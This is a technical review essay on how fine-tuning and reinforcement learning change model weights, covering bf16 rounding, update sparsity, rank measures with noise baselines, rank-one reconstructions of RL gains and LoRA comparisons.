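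Singh (October 2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured the damage from rounding in vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and instructions and output robot movements. The study uses supervised fine-tuning, not RL, but the rounding works the same way. Singh examined 12 open codebases and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe that stored the trained weights in bf16 with no fp32 copy. Four of those recipes trained full weight matrices. The other five trained small added matrices at learning rates high enough for full-size steps to survive rounding.

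In Singh's own runs without an fp32 copy of the weights, checks every 100 steps found that rounding erased 79% to 99% of the updates to bf16 weights. The share was this high because most of Adam's steps were much smaller than the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0001, steps of that size would have left only 12% of the weights unchanged in SmolVLA, the smaller of the two models. With an fp32 copy, at most 0.2% of SmolVLA's trained weights stayed the same in a step.

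Singh then compared success on simulated object-handling tasks. "Without copy" means the LeRobot codebase's recipe, which stores most but not all of the trained weights in bf16.

| Model | Learning rate | Success without copy | Success with fp32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
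| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

The damage was greatest at the low learning rates, where more of the steps fall below the threshold. It barely showed in the training loss. At SmolVLA's default learning rate, the final loss was 0.29 without the copy and 0.26 with it, but the success rate differed by ten percentage points.

The size of these gaps may not carry over to other settings. Both models were undertrained at the lower rates, even with the fp32 copy. When SmolVLA replanned its movements more often, the gap at the default rate shrank to 4.2 points. Singh also compared the two kinds of storage only at equal learning rates. A higher rate might recover some of what bf16 storage loses, since losing small steps acts much like lowering the rate. Conversely, Singh cites two reports, each based on a single run, in which RL training collapsed after the experimenters added an fp32 copy without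 lowering the learning rate. Singh also cites a language-model distillation experiment in which an fp32 copy raised the score from 0.143 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Shenfeld and colleagues saw no loss of performance in bf16, while Singh saw large losses. The results are compatible because the models, tasks and learning rates all differ, so we can't assume the erased updates were unimportant without testing the model in question.

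Lost updates can also make supervised training look sparse. Singh examined 40 public versions of SmolVLA that users had fine-tuned at the default learning rate. In the median version, 22% of the weights in six sampled matrices were still bit-for-bit the same as in the base model. Singh also cites work on small language models in which full fine-tuning never changed 77% to 98% of the weights stored in bf16. An auditor who finds a sparse update therefore needs to know whether the developer kept master weights. An unchanged weight ended training close to where it began if the developer kept them, but otherwise training may have pushed it in one direction throughout without effect.

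### Why rounding alone is not enough

Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 makes updates look sparser but deny that it is the root cause. The RL library they used, verl, keeps the optimizer's state and the accumulated gradients in fp32, so small steps can add up. They argue that bf16 precision amplifies a pattern already present in the updates, and they propose that the geometry of the pretrained weights determines which weights move far enough to show in bf16.

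The arithmetic supports the first part of this reply. At 0.0000005, the median learning rate of the RL models in the original survey, a weight of 0.02 needs 123 full-size steps in one direction before it rounds to a different bf16 value. After 1,000 such steps it would have moved 0.0005, about four times the gap between bf16 values. Many RL runs last for hundreds or thousands of steps, so consistent updates would have changed most of the weights. If a run kept master weights and a stored value still ended up the same, the updates must have largely cancelled out or been much smaller than the learning rate.

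Geometry did not necessarily determine which weights changed, because rounding also makes small weights more likely to change. Representable values are closer together around a small weight, so a smaller update is enough to change it. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed weights of small magnitude more often than expected by chance. Runs that start from the same base model also start with the same small weights, so rounding would make them change overlapping sets of weights even if their gradients had nothing in common. To show that some further mechanism guides the updates, a comparison has to account for the sizes of the weights rather than treat every weight as equally likely to change.

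Rounding alone also cannot explain the contrast between SFT and RL. The released SFT and RL models are both in bf16, with the same gaps between values. If SFT moves most weights far enough to round to different values and RL does not, the net movements must differ because of how the models were trained.

### Which explanations can hold together

Small learning rates are an obvious possible explanation for that difference. The median rate for the survey's SFT models was ten times that for its RL models. If every update pushed in the same direction, a weight of 0.02 would leave its rounding cell after 13 steps at the SFT rate and 123 at the RL rate. If the directions were random, it would take about 150 and 15,000 steps. A tenfold difference in learning rate can therefore become a hundredfold difference in the training needed to produce a visible change, even with the same data.

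Learning rates don't fully explain sparsity either. In the distillation experiment by Piskorz and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.00001 left more than 85% of weights unchanged. The survey's SFT models had a median rate half as high, yet at most 15% of their weights stayed unchanged. The number of training steps and how consistently the training examples push each weight could each explain part of this difference.

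The familiar-data explanation of Mukherjee and colleagues is most plausible under that last possibility. Adam removes most of the gradient's scale, which weakens the simplest version of the explanation, that familiar text produces small gradients and therefore small changes. The exception is gradients small enough to be comparable to ε, which Miahi and Belilovsky consider rare in RL. A version based on the gradients' direction is more plausible. Answers that the model would rarely write could push many weights the same way for a long time, while RL on the model's own answers might push them back and forth, and Adam would preserve that difference. The distillation experiment is evidence against even this version, at least for small students.

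All three explanations can be true at once because they concern different parts of the process. Rounding determines how large a weight's accumulated update must be before its stored value changes. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how large that update can get. The data may affect how much the individual updates cancel out. The evidence rules out the stronger claim that most weights receive no gradient during RL, since gradients are nonzero and fp32 master weights change almost everywhere.

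The role of the data is the least settled of the three. A direct test would train one base model with SFT and with RL, using the same learning rate and number of steps, and save the fp32 master weights from both runs. Researchers could then compare each weight's movement with its distance to the edge of its rounding cell. If the movements were similar in both runs, the difference between SFT and RL in released models would be due to learning rates and training length. If weights moved less under RL, the cause would have to be the training data or the objective.

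## How many directions an update has

An update that changes billions of weights could still be simple if the changes follow a few patterns. The second step of the hopeful argument relies on this, since it holds that an RL update has few effective directions. That is a claim about rank, which is separate from sparsity, as two small updates show:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&2&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad O = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\2\\3\\4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1&2&1&3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&2&1&3\\ 2&4&2&6\\ 3&6&3&9\\ 4&8&4&12 \end{pmatrix}$$

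D changes only 4 of 16 weights, so its sparsity is 75%. Its rank is still 4, the maximum, because it makes a separate correction for each of the four inputs. O changes all 16 weights, but every row is a multiple of the first, so its rank is 1. O adds some multiple of (1, 2, 3, 4) to the output, whatever the input.

Sparsity does not lead to low rank in large matrices. *GeoRA* (2026), which proposes a training method for RLVR, compared sparse random matrices with dense ones and found their singular values nearly indistinguishable.

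### Nearly full rank and approximately low rank

Mukherjee and colleagues computed the rank of the update matrices in four of their models. The average rank was 99.8% of the maximum for Tülu 3 8B (DPO), 99.5% for Eurus 7B (PRIME), 99.4% for DeepSeekMath 7B (GRPO) and 99.2% for a Llama-3 8B model (KTO). They concluded that the updates, though sparse, span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

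In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead call RL updates approximately low rank and say that this property is completely absent in SFT and distillation. They measured the norm of each update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then measured it again keeping only the update's strongest direction, or only the strongest 1% of its directions. The table includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

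| Training method | Average norm of update | Share of norm, strongest direction | Share of norm, top 1% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 36.5% |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 29.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 24.1% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.5% | 24.8% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 27.7% |

DAPO's update is the most concentrated in both columns, but the other methods in the table do not divide clearly into low-rank ones and the rest. Cai and colleagues describe DPO and on-policy distillation as clearly low rank, yet ordinary distillation has a larger share of its update's norm in the strongest direction than either. SFT also has a larger share in the top 1% of directions than DPO.

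The two papers' numbers are compatible. Exact rank is the number of nonzero singular values, however tiny. If a developer added a rank-one update to a model and stored the result in bf16, rounding errors would usually make the stored update full rank. Software partly avoids this problem by ignoring singular values below some tolerance, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the one they used. A rank of 99% therefore means that almost every direction is present, but it doesn't measure how strong any of them is.

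The percentages from Cai and colleagues are also consistent with an update spread across many directions. They are shares of the update's norm, so they must be squared to give shares of the squared norm, often called the energy, which adds up across directions. The strongest direction of the DAPO update accounts for roughly 4% of the energy, and the top 1% of directions account for about 13%, which leaves about 87% for the other 99%.

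### Five measures on one list of numbers

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compares five softer measures of rank. All of them use only the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ of the update, where r is the maximum possible rank. Suppose an update has ten singular values:

$$8,\; 4,\; 2,\; 2,\; 2,\; 2,\; 1,\; 1,\; 1,\; 1$$

The squares of the singular values add up to 100, so the shares of energy p are 0.64 for the first, 0.16 for the second, 0.04 for each of the next four and 0.01 for each of the last four. The singular values themselves add up to 24.

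| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | all ten exceed 0.08 | 10 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | exp(2.02) | 7.6 |
| 90% energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 0.64 + 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.92 | 5 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σpᵢ² | 1/0.442 | 2.3 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁², or 1/p₁ | 100/64 | 1.6 |

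The same update has ten directions by the first measure and fewer than two by the last because the measures give different weight to the strongest directions. A weak direction counts fully towards the threshold count but hardly affects the stable rank. If all ten singular values were equal, every measure would give 10 except the 90% energy rank, which would give 9.

Three of the five are versions of one formula, the exponential of the Rényi entropy:

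$$R_\alpha = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Bigr)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Setting α to 0 gives the number of nonzero directions, which the threshold count approximates. Setting α to 2 gives the participation ratio, and letting it grow without limit gives the stable rank. For any matrix, R falls or stays the same as α grows, so it is unsurprising that an update's stable rank is lower than its threshold count. A researcher can therefore get a low or high number by choosing the measure. Interpreting that number requires knowing the value for an update without any structure.

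### What random noise scores

Altaf uses a matrix of independent random numbers as the baseline. If the matrix has m rows and n columns and its entries have variance 1, its energy is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n. Its stable rank is therefore close to

$$\frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

A square matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of about a quarter of its maximum rank. For an 896-by-896 matrix, that is about 224, so measuring a stable rank of 224 in a real update of that size wouldn't be evidence that the update is low rank.

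To see how real updates compare, Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. (MLP layers are the blocks between attention layers.) Each model had four separate runs with the same optimizer settings and number of training tokens. One run was SFT on 10,000 instruction-answer pairs. The others trained on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on the same Wikipedia articles with the words in each article scrambled. Two further runs applied DPO to the SFT version of Qwen. The weights stayed in fp32 so that rounding would not erase small steps.

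The table gives results for Qwen as fractions of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices. The noise row comes from subtracting two random initialisations of the same model.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
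| DPO update, half the preferences swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Scrambled-text update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |

The SFT update has 97% of full rank by threshold count, only 2% below noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measures describe the same singular values, which show a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, with most of the energy in the weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, compared with 0.6% in noise. Removing it still leaves the stable rank at 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise treated the same way, so a single outlier does not explain the gap.

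The threshold is also arbitrary. If a direction must be at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one to count, instead of a hundredth, the SFT update has 18% fewer directions than noise. The same SFT data gave SmolLM2 an even more concentrated update, with a stable rank of 0.025, compared with 0.354 for noise.

These figures come from SFT, so concentration is not unique to RL. They also change how to interpret the 99% figures that Mukherjee and colleagues reported. If their tolerance was close to machine precision, noise would have scored about 100%, so a result of 99% could not have distinguished a concentrated update from a diffuse one.

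### Concentration without learning

Noise is a weak baseline, because pretrained weights also have a stable rank well below that of noise, as does the difference between two unrelated models. Altaf found such an unrelated pair in the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The SFT version had not been trained from the main release of the base model, and the two did not share an initialisation. Their difference still had a stable rank of 0.077, close to the 0.080 of the real SFT update. A simple check of the similarity between the two sets of weights immediately revealed the mismatch, which the rank measures had not detected.

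*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026), which examined 12 chains of SFT and RL, may also have measured updates from the wrong starting model. It reports that an SFT update and a GRPO update to a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model were nearly identical in direction and size. It lists Qwen3-14B as the starting point, but Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base for what appears to be the same pair. If Zhu and colleagues are right, both measured updates include the difference between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-14B-Base, which alone could make them look alike.

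A stricter test is whether fine-tuning for a particular purpose gives the update a distinctive shape. In Altaf's runs on Qwen it did not, with stable ranks of 0.097 for SFT, 0.093 for Wikipedia and 0.094 for code. On SmolLM2 the data made a measurable difference, but SFT fell between Wikipedia and code. Scrambled text gave the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in one direction in Qwen and 21% in SmolLM2. A model can learn little from such text beyond which words are common. Altaf tested whether the strongest directions made common words more probable, but found a similar pattern in other runs and leaves the result unexplained.

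The DPO experiment is the most relevant to preference training. It used 10,000 pairs of answers, and the control run used the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. The control therefore had the same text and amount of training but no consistent preference to learn. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the control 51%, about chance.

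The real DPO update and the control update had the same norm and nearly the same score on every rank measure. Their directions were also similar. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates on a scale where 1 means the two sets span the same space and random directions score about 0.02 to 0.04. Real DPO and the control scored 0.27, and two runs of real DPO with different random seeds and data samples scored 0.28.

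An auditor who looked only at the shape and the strongest directions of these updates would have had almost no way to tell which model had learned the preferences. The result does not rule out a trace of the preferences in weaker directions or in small differences within the strong ones, because the control kept half the pairs unchanged, the model learned the preferences only moderately well, and 16 directions are a small part of each matrix.

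The experiments were also limited to models of at most 0.5 billion weights, and one independent researcher ran them on a single small graphics card. The researcher used DPO only on Qwen and did not run RL on sampled answers. But the general pattern held in thirteen comparisons of released models with up to 8 billion weights. In these comparisons, the updates' rank by threshold count was 91% to 99% of full rank, while their stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise.

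### An RL stage at the limit of bf16

One of those thirteen comparisons isolates an RL stage. OLMo 2 1B went through SFT, DPO and then RL, and its developers published a checkpoint after each stage.

| Stage | Norm of update, relative to the weights | Entries exactly zero | Directions above rounding error | Threshold count | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.8% | 0% | – | 0.939 | 0.080 |
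| DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 13% | 0.908 | 0.012 |
| RL | 0.3% | 52% | 3% | 0.922 | 0.013 |
| Noise | – | – | – | 0.993 | 0.336 |

The fourth column depends on a simulation. Rounding to bf16 adds a small error to each weight, and these errors form a matrix with singular values of its own. Altaf generated such errors for both checkpoints and found the largest singular value that they produced. Rounding alone cannot create a stronger direction than that, so any direction of the update above this level must reflect training. (The SFT row has no entry because the model before SFT is stored in fp32.)

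Only 3% of the RL update's directions pass the test. The update has 92% of full rank by threshold count, but much of that count may be rounding error. A high count in a small bf16 update is therefore weak evidence that RL made a diffuse change. The 3% is a conservative estimate, because the simulation treats the errors in the two checkpoints as independent. If a weight barely moved, the two errors are nearly the same and mostly cancel in the subtraction, so some directions that fail the test may be real.

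The stable rank of 0.013 is about 26 times lower than that of noise and six times lower than that of the SFT stage. This is consistent with an update that has a few strong directions, but Altaf draws no conclusion about RL from it because so little of the update exceeds rounding error. Checkpoints of the fp32 master weights would show how many directions the training produced.

### Equal rank, opposite effect

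Some studies measure the rank of the full weight matrix W before and after training instead of the rank of ΔW. *Timber*, a 2025 paper that Altaf re-examines, found that post-training (all training after pretraining) hardly changes the entropy effective rank of W, and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. Altaf repeated the measurement on Qwen3-0.6B, then replaced the real update with random ones that had the same norm in every matrix. Altaf tested the model's ability on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

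| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% | – |
| Base model + random update, first draw | 4.1% | 0.50% |
| Base model + random update, second draw | 4.8% | not given |
| Base model + random directions with the real update's singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Base model + real update (the released instruct model) | 64.5% | 0.13% |

All the updates left the effective rank almost unchanged, but the random ones destroyed most of the model's ability. The fourth row matters most for judging an update by its rank, because that update has exactly the same singular values as the real one and so gets the same score on all five measures. Only its directions differ, yet it cut accuracy to about 6%.

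The experiment covers one model and one task, and the base and instruct models received different prompts. Many answers from the damaged models also ran past the length limit, but length does not explain the collapse, because only 7% to 8% of their finished answers were correct, against 63% for the base model. A more important limitation for RL is that Qwen3-0.6B's update was 12.7% of the size of its weights, while OLMo 2's RL stage changed the weights by 0.3%. The experiment therefore does not show that random noise as small as OLMo 2's update would ruin a model.

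In *GRRR*, Qi and colleagues compared the singular values of W before and after each SFT or RL stage and found a cosine similarity above 0.9999 each time. They suggest that post-training mostly reorganises a matrix's directions without changing its singular values much. The similarity is weak evidence for this, though they may be right. No singular value of W can move by more than the largest singular value of ΔW, so any sufficiently small update leaves the large ones nearly unchanged, whether the update is useful, useless or harmful.

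### What "low rank" can mean for RL

Full-parameter RL updates are best described as having a few unusually strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones, so they are not low-rank in the strict sense. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) found one large singular value, a rapid drop, and then a slow, almost linear decline in the models they examined. The tail held nearly all the energy. When they kept only the strongest direction of each update and rescaled it to the full update's norm, scores on most tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety fell in four of five models. An auditor who discarded the tail as noise could therefore miss changes in behaviour, though the rescaling may have caused some of the drop in scores.

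Ye and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the strong direction. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of two vectors,

$$\nabla_W = \delta\, x^{\top}$$

where x is the layer's input and δ measures how the token's probability responds to the layer's output. Like the matrix O above, it has rank one. The argument explains why an update might have a few dominant directions if many tokens push the same way. It doesn't explain why RL should differ from SFT, because SFT gradients have the same form, and a sum of many different rank-one matrices can have full rank.

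Whether RL updates are more concentrated than SFT updates is still open. The figures from Cai and colleagues correspond to stable ranks of very roughly 27 for DAPO and 170 for SFT, while noise in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a common size in 8-billion-weight models, would have a stable rank of 1,024. Both updates are therefore concentrated, the RL update much more so. But their SFT run used different data and ten times the learning rate of their RL runs. The amount of training can also matter. When Altaf trained on code for about 2.5 times as many steps, the update became less concentrated in both models. A low learning rate or a short run might therefore produce a small update with a low stable rank, whatever the training objective.

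Evidence from other kinds of model is mixed. In models that process images and text, *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) found that SFT's updates were the most concentrated of the methods it compared on three measures, including the share of the norm in the strongest direction. In robot-control models, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the rank of RL updates depends on the component. In the GR00T models, RL updates needed only 3 or 4 directions per matrix in some normalisation and timing components, but 9.8% to 21.6% of the available rank in attention and MLP matrices. Many weights changed in all of these components, so the low-rank updates were not sparse. In SmolVLA, one timing component needed 7 or 8 directions after RL and 156 after training on demonstrations, while attention and MLP updates stayed high rank.

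Developers sometimes limit the rank of an update themselves. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, so its rank cannot exceed a limit chosen in advance. A rank of 16 in such a model reflects the developer's setting and isn't evidence of what RL would have done without it. The number of directions that matter can also be smaller than the limit. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that RLVR with LoRA limits of 128 or more still concentrated the energy of the update in a small number of directions.

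Calling an RL update "low rank" is therefore informative only if researchers also state the measure, give the score of noise for matrices of the same shape, and compare the update with one from another kind of training at a similar learning rate and length. Even then, the label describes how the update's energy is spread and doesn't show which directions affect behaviour. To support Cai and colleagues' stronger claim, that one direction per matrix recovers nearly all of the gain in reasoning, researchers have to remove directions from the update and test the resulting model.

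## How few directions are enough for the gain

A few directions can produce most of an update's measured benefit even when the update contains thousands. Rank measures describe the whole update, so to find out how many directions are enough for the gain, researchers have to build a model from part of the update and test it. Cai and colleagues did this and reported that the strongest direction in each weight matrix's update reproduces nearly all of RL's improvement in reasoning.

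### Rebuilding a model from its strongest directions

The test has four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's matrix from the RL model's matrix to get ΔW.
2. Decompose ΔW and keep only its strongest part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Scale that part up until its norm equals the norm of the whole update.
4. Add the result to the base model's matrix, repeat for the other matrices, and run the reasoning tests.

The rebuilt matrix is therefore

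$$W_{\text{rebuilt}} = W_{\text{before}} + \lVert \Delta W \rVert \, u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

where ‖ΔW‖ is the norm of the update. "Rank one" here means one direction per matrix. Qwen3-8B has 252 attention and MLP matrices, so its rank-one version still has 252 separate corrections.

Across models of 7 to 32 billion weights, the rebuilt models kept 99.17% of the RL models' accuracy on average, and a few were slightly more accurate than the originals. The paper's abstract lists 8 models and 7 algorithms, but its introduction lists 13 models and 10 algorithms. Both algorithm counts seem to include SFT and distillation, which did not show the effect. The main experiments cover five RL algorithms.

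The abstract describes the result as recovering over 99% of the performance *gains*, but the main measure is relative accuracy, the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the RL model's. This measure is lenient because a base model that already solves many problems scores well on it without any update. One of Cai and colleagues' DAPO runs had 96% relative accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when the run was only 40% complete.

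Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, calculated both figures for a similar DAPO run. The base model solved 62.0% of MATH problems, the RL model 76.2% and the rank-one model 75.8%. The rank-one model kept 99.5% of the RL model's accuracy and 97.2% of its gain over the base model. The share of the gain is the stricter measure, because the base model already had 81% of the RL model's accuracy, and the result holds up under it, at least in this run.

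Cai and colleagues tested a narrow range of tasks. Five of their six benchmarks are mathematical, and the sixth, GPQA, consists of science questions. They also trained a model with 4 billion weights by self-play on a simple form of poker. The final model won 65% of its games against a fixed opponent, and its rank-one version won 62%.

### The contrast with supervised training

Cai and colleagues ran the same test on other kinds of training, keeping either the strongest direction or a larger share of the directions. The table gives relative accuracy on MATH-500.

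| Training method | Strongest direction | Top 10% | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 62.3% | 74.5% | 88.3% | 93.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| SFT | 2.5% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 46.8% |
| Distillation on a teacher's answers | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 23.3% |

They conclude that RL concentrates its benefit in one direction while SFT spreads it over many, but that alone doesn't explain why the SFT figures are so low. A relative accuracy of 2.5% means that the rebuilt model solved at most 2.5% of the problems, whereas its base, Qwen3-8B-Base, solved 62% of MATH problems in Ji and colleagues' tests. If the rebuilt model had lost only the benefit of SFT, it should have scored about as well as the base model, but it had also lost most of the ability it started with.

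The rescaling probably did much of the damage. The average SFT update had about a thousand times the norm of the DAPO update, and the test puts all of that norm into one direction. For SFT, the test therefore also measures how large a change in a single direction the model can undergo without losing accuracy. But rescaling cannot easily explain the result in the last column, and the paper does not explain it either. The weakest tenth of the directions holds little of an update's norm, so removing it requires hardly any rescaling, yet the SFT model still lost more than half its accuracy.

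A fairer comparison would give the RL and SFT directions the same norm. Ji and colleagues came closer by adding a twentieth of each update to a different model. At that strength, the rescaled SFT direction did no harm and worked slightly better than the full SFT update on two of three benchmarks, though the advantage was larger for RL.

### Rescaling and random directions

The rescaling also matters for RL. The strongest direction of the DAPO update has about 19% of the update's norm, so the test makes it roughly five times stronger than in the trained model. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the full norm, which is still more than three times the direction's natural strength. The rebuilt model is therefore a different model that performs like the RL model, and its success doesn't prove that the RL model's gain comes from that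 direction alone.

When Cai and colleagues tested directions one at a time, the strongest was clearly the best, but several others with large singular values also produced substantial gains. They take this as a sign that the strong directions all serve one pattern of reasoning. It could also mean that the base model is easy to improve and that many different updates would work. Testing random directions of the same norm would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such control.

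Ji and colleagues did try random directions, in a different setting. They took the RL update of a Qwen3 language model and added a twentieth of it to the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, a related model that also reads images. They tested the result on MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures. Every row below also includes a twentieth of the difference between the two models before RL.

| RL component added | MathVista accuracy |
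|---|---|
| None | 74.70% |
| Full update | 76.70% |
| Strongest direction, natural strength | 75.20% |
| Strongest direction, rescaled | 81.00% |
| Random direction, rescaled (mean of ten draws) | 74.05% |
| Weakest direction, rescaled | 73.10% |

The random directions did not help, so the strongest direction must carry something specific to the training. At its natural strength, that direction added only half a point, which confirms how much the result depends on rescaling. Keeping more directions made the transfer worse, and accuracy fell to 78.30% at 16 directions per matrix. These results come from a model that RL never trained, and the random-direction control would be more informative on the original model.

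### The path over training

Cai and colleagues also tracked the strongest output direction u₁ from checkpoint to checkpoint. They report that it moves along a nearly straight path, and that a linear formula can relate its position to the model's accuracy with an average R² of 0.914. (R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the formula accounts for.)

That R² is weaker evidence than it looks. The direction has thousands of coordinates but there are far fewer checkpoints, and the fitting method, partial least squares, finds the combination of coordinates that best follows accuracy. With 40 checkpoints and 4,096 coordinates of random noise, the same method would give an R² of about 0.99.

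In a harder test, Cai and colleagues used the first 40% of a training run to extrapolate the strongest direction to the end, then compared the result with the fully trained model. The scores are averages over six benchmarks. RLOO is another policy gradient method.

| Algorithm | At 40% of training | Extrapolated | Fully trained | Share of remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 | 99% |
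| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 | 66% |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

The extrapolation improved all three models, so the early direction contains information about where training is heading. It came close to replacing the rest of the run only for DAPO. The paper's claim that the method keeps more than 96% of final performance is again based on relative accuracy, which hides the difference between the algorithms. MATH-500, one of the six benchmarks, is not an independent check because the fit used accuracy on it.

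### What the strongest direction may carry

The gain may come partly from how the model begins its solutions. Cai and colleagues had the unmodified base model continue from the first 20 tokens of the rank-one model's answers, roughly one sentence, and it came close to the accuracy of the full RL model. The words that RL favoured and the base model would not have produced included openings such as "Alright" and transitions such as "Wait".

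Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, improved models' maths scores by fixing only the first tokens of each answer. When they made Olmo-3-7B, an openly documented model, start with two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with RL. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the level of its RL version, but did not improve its programming score.

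In the runs by Wang and colleagues, RL raised the probability of the two-token opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The base and RL models' predictions differed most on the first two tokens and were largely similar after that when both models were given the same preceding text. Editing the base model's weights to make the opening more likely also recovered a similar gain.

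If much of the measured gain comes from choosing a better opening, it is less surprising that one direction per matrix can produce it. That would also explain why several directions work, since the base model could complete the solution after any change that makes the right opening likely. But the evidence for this explanation comes from mathematics and programming tasks that the base models could already often solve, so it may not apply to RL that teaches a model something it could not do before.

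### Implicit reward overfitting

To test what directions other than the strongest do, Ye and colleagues trained two models with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school math problems. They then compared each run with a second version in which, every 10 steps, they kept only the strongest direction of the accumulated update and continued training from there.

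The second version earned clearly less reward during training but did only slightly worse on held-out problems. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. On their account, the weaker directions help the model earn reward on training problems without making it better at new ones.

The gap has other possible explanations. RL scores an answer before learning from it, so during a first pass through the data the training reward is measured on problems the model hasn't seen, and memorising them could not raise it. The paper also shows only one pair of runs per model and has no control that simplifies the update in some other way. A more direct test would score both finished models on the same training and held-out problems.

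*Learning to Foresee* (2026) also finds that many components of an RL update add to its norm but contribute little to reasoning scores. These components may still affect other behaviour. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, safety scores fell markedly when the periodic replacement kept only the strongest direction. The single extraction after training, described earlier, also lowered safety scores in most models.

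The authors infer that the weaker directions preserve a model's general abilities, although their conclusion once credits the strongest direction with this by mistake. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-R1 allow a closer look, because they also list the scores of what appears to be its starting model:

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Strongest direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
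| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Full RL left three of the scores almost unchanged, while the rescaled direction lowered all three below their starting level. The weaker directions may have offset harm done by the strongest one, or the rescaling may have caused harm that was absent from the RL model. On MMLU-Pro, the one test that RL improved, the strongest direction kept only about 58% of the gain. That percentage is rough because the margins of error are one to two points, but it is well short of 99%.

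### Confining RL from the start

All these experiments train every weight and discard most of the update afterwards. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) sets the limit in advance by training only the two thin matrices B and A:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers. At rank one, B is a single column and A a single row, so LoRA trains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers, about 2,000 times fewer. The optimizer can look for the best update within that limit, which makes this a different test from cutting down a finished update.

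*LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA with full training on mathematical problems. It tried many learning rates for each, because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full training. With RL, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full training even at rank one. With SFT on larger datasets, low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because it ran out of capacity.

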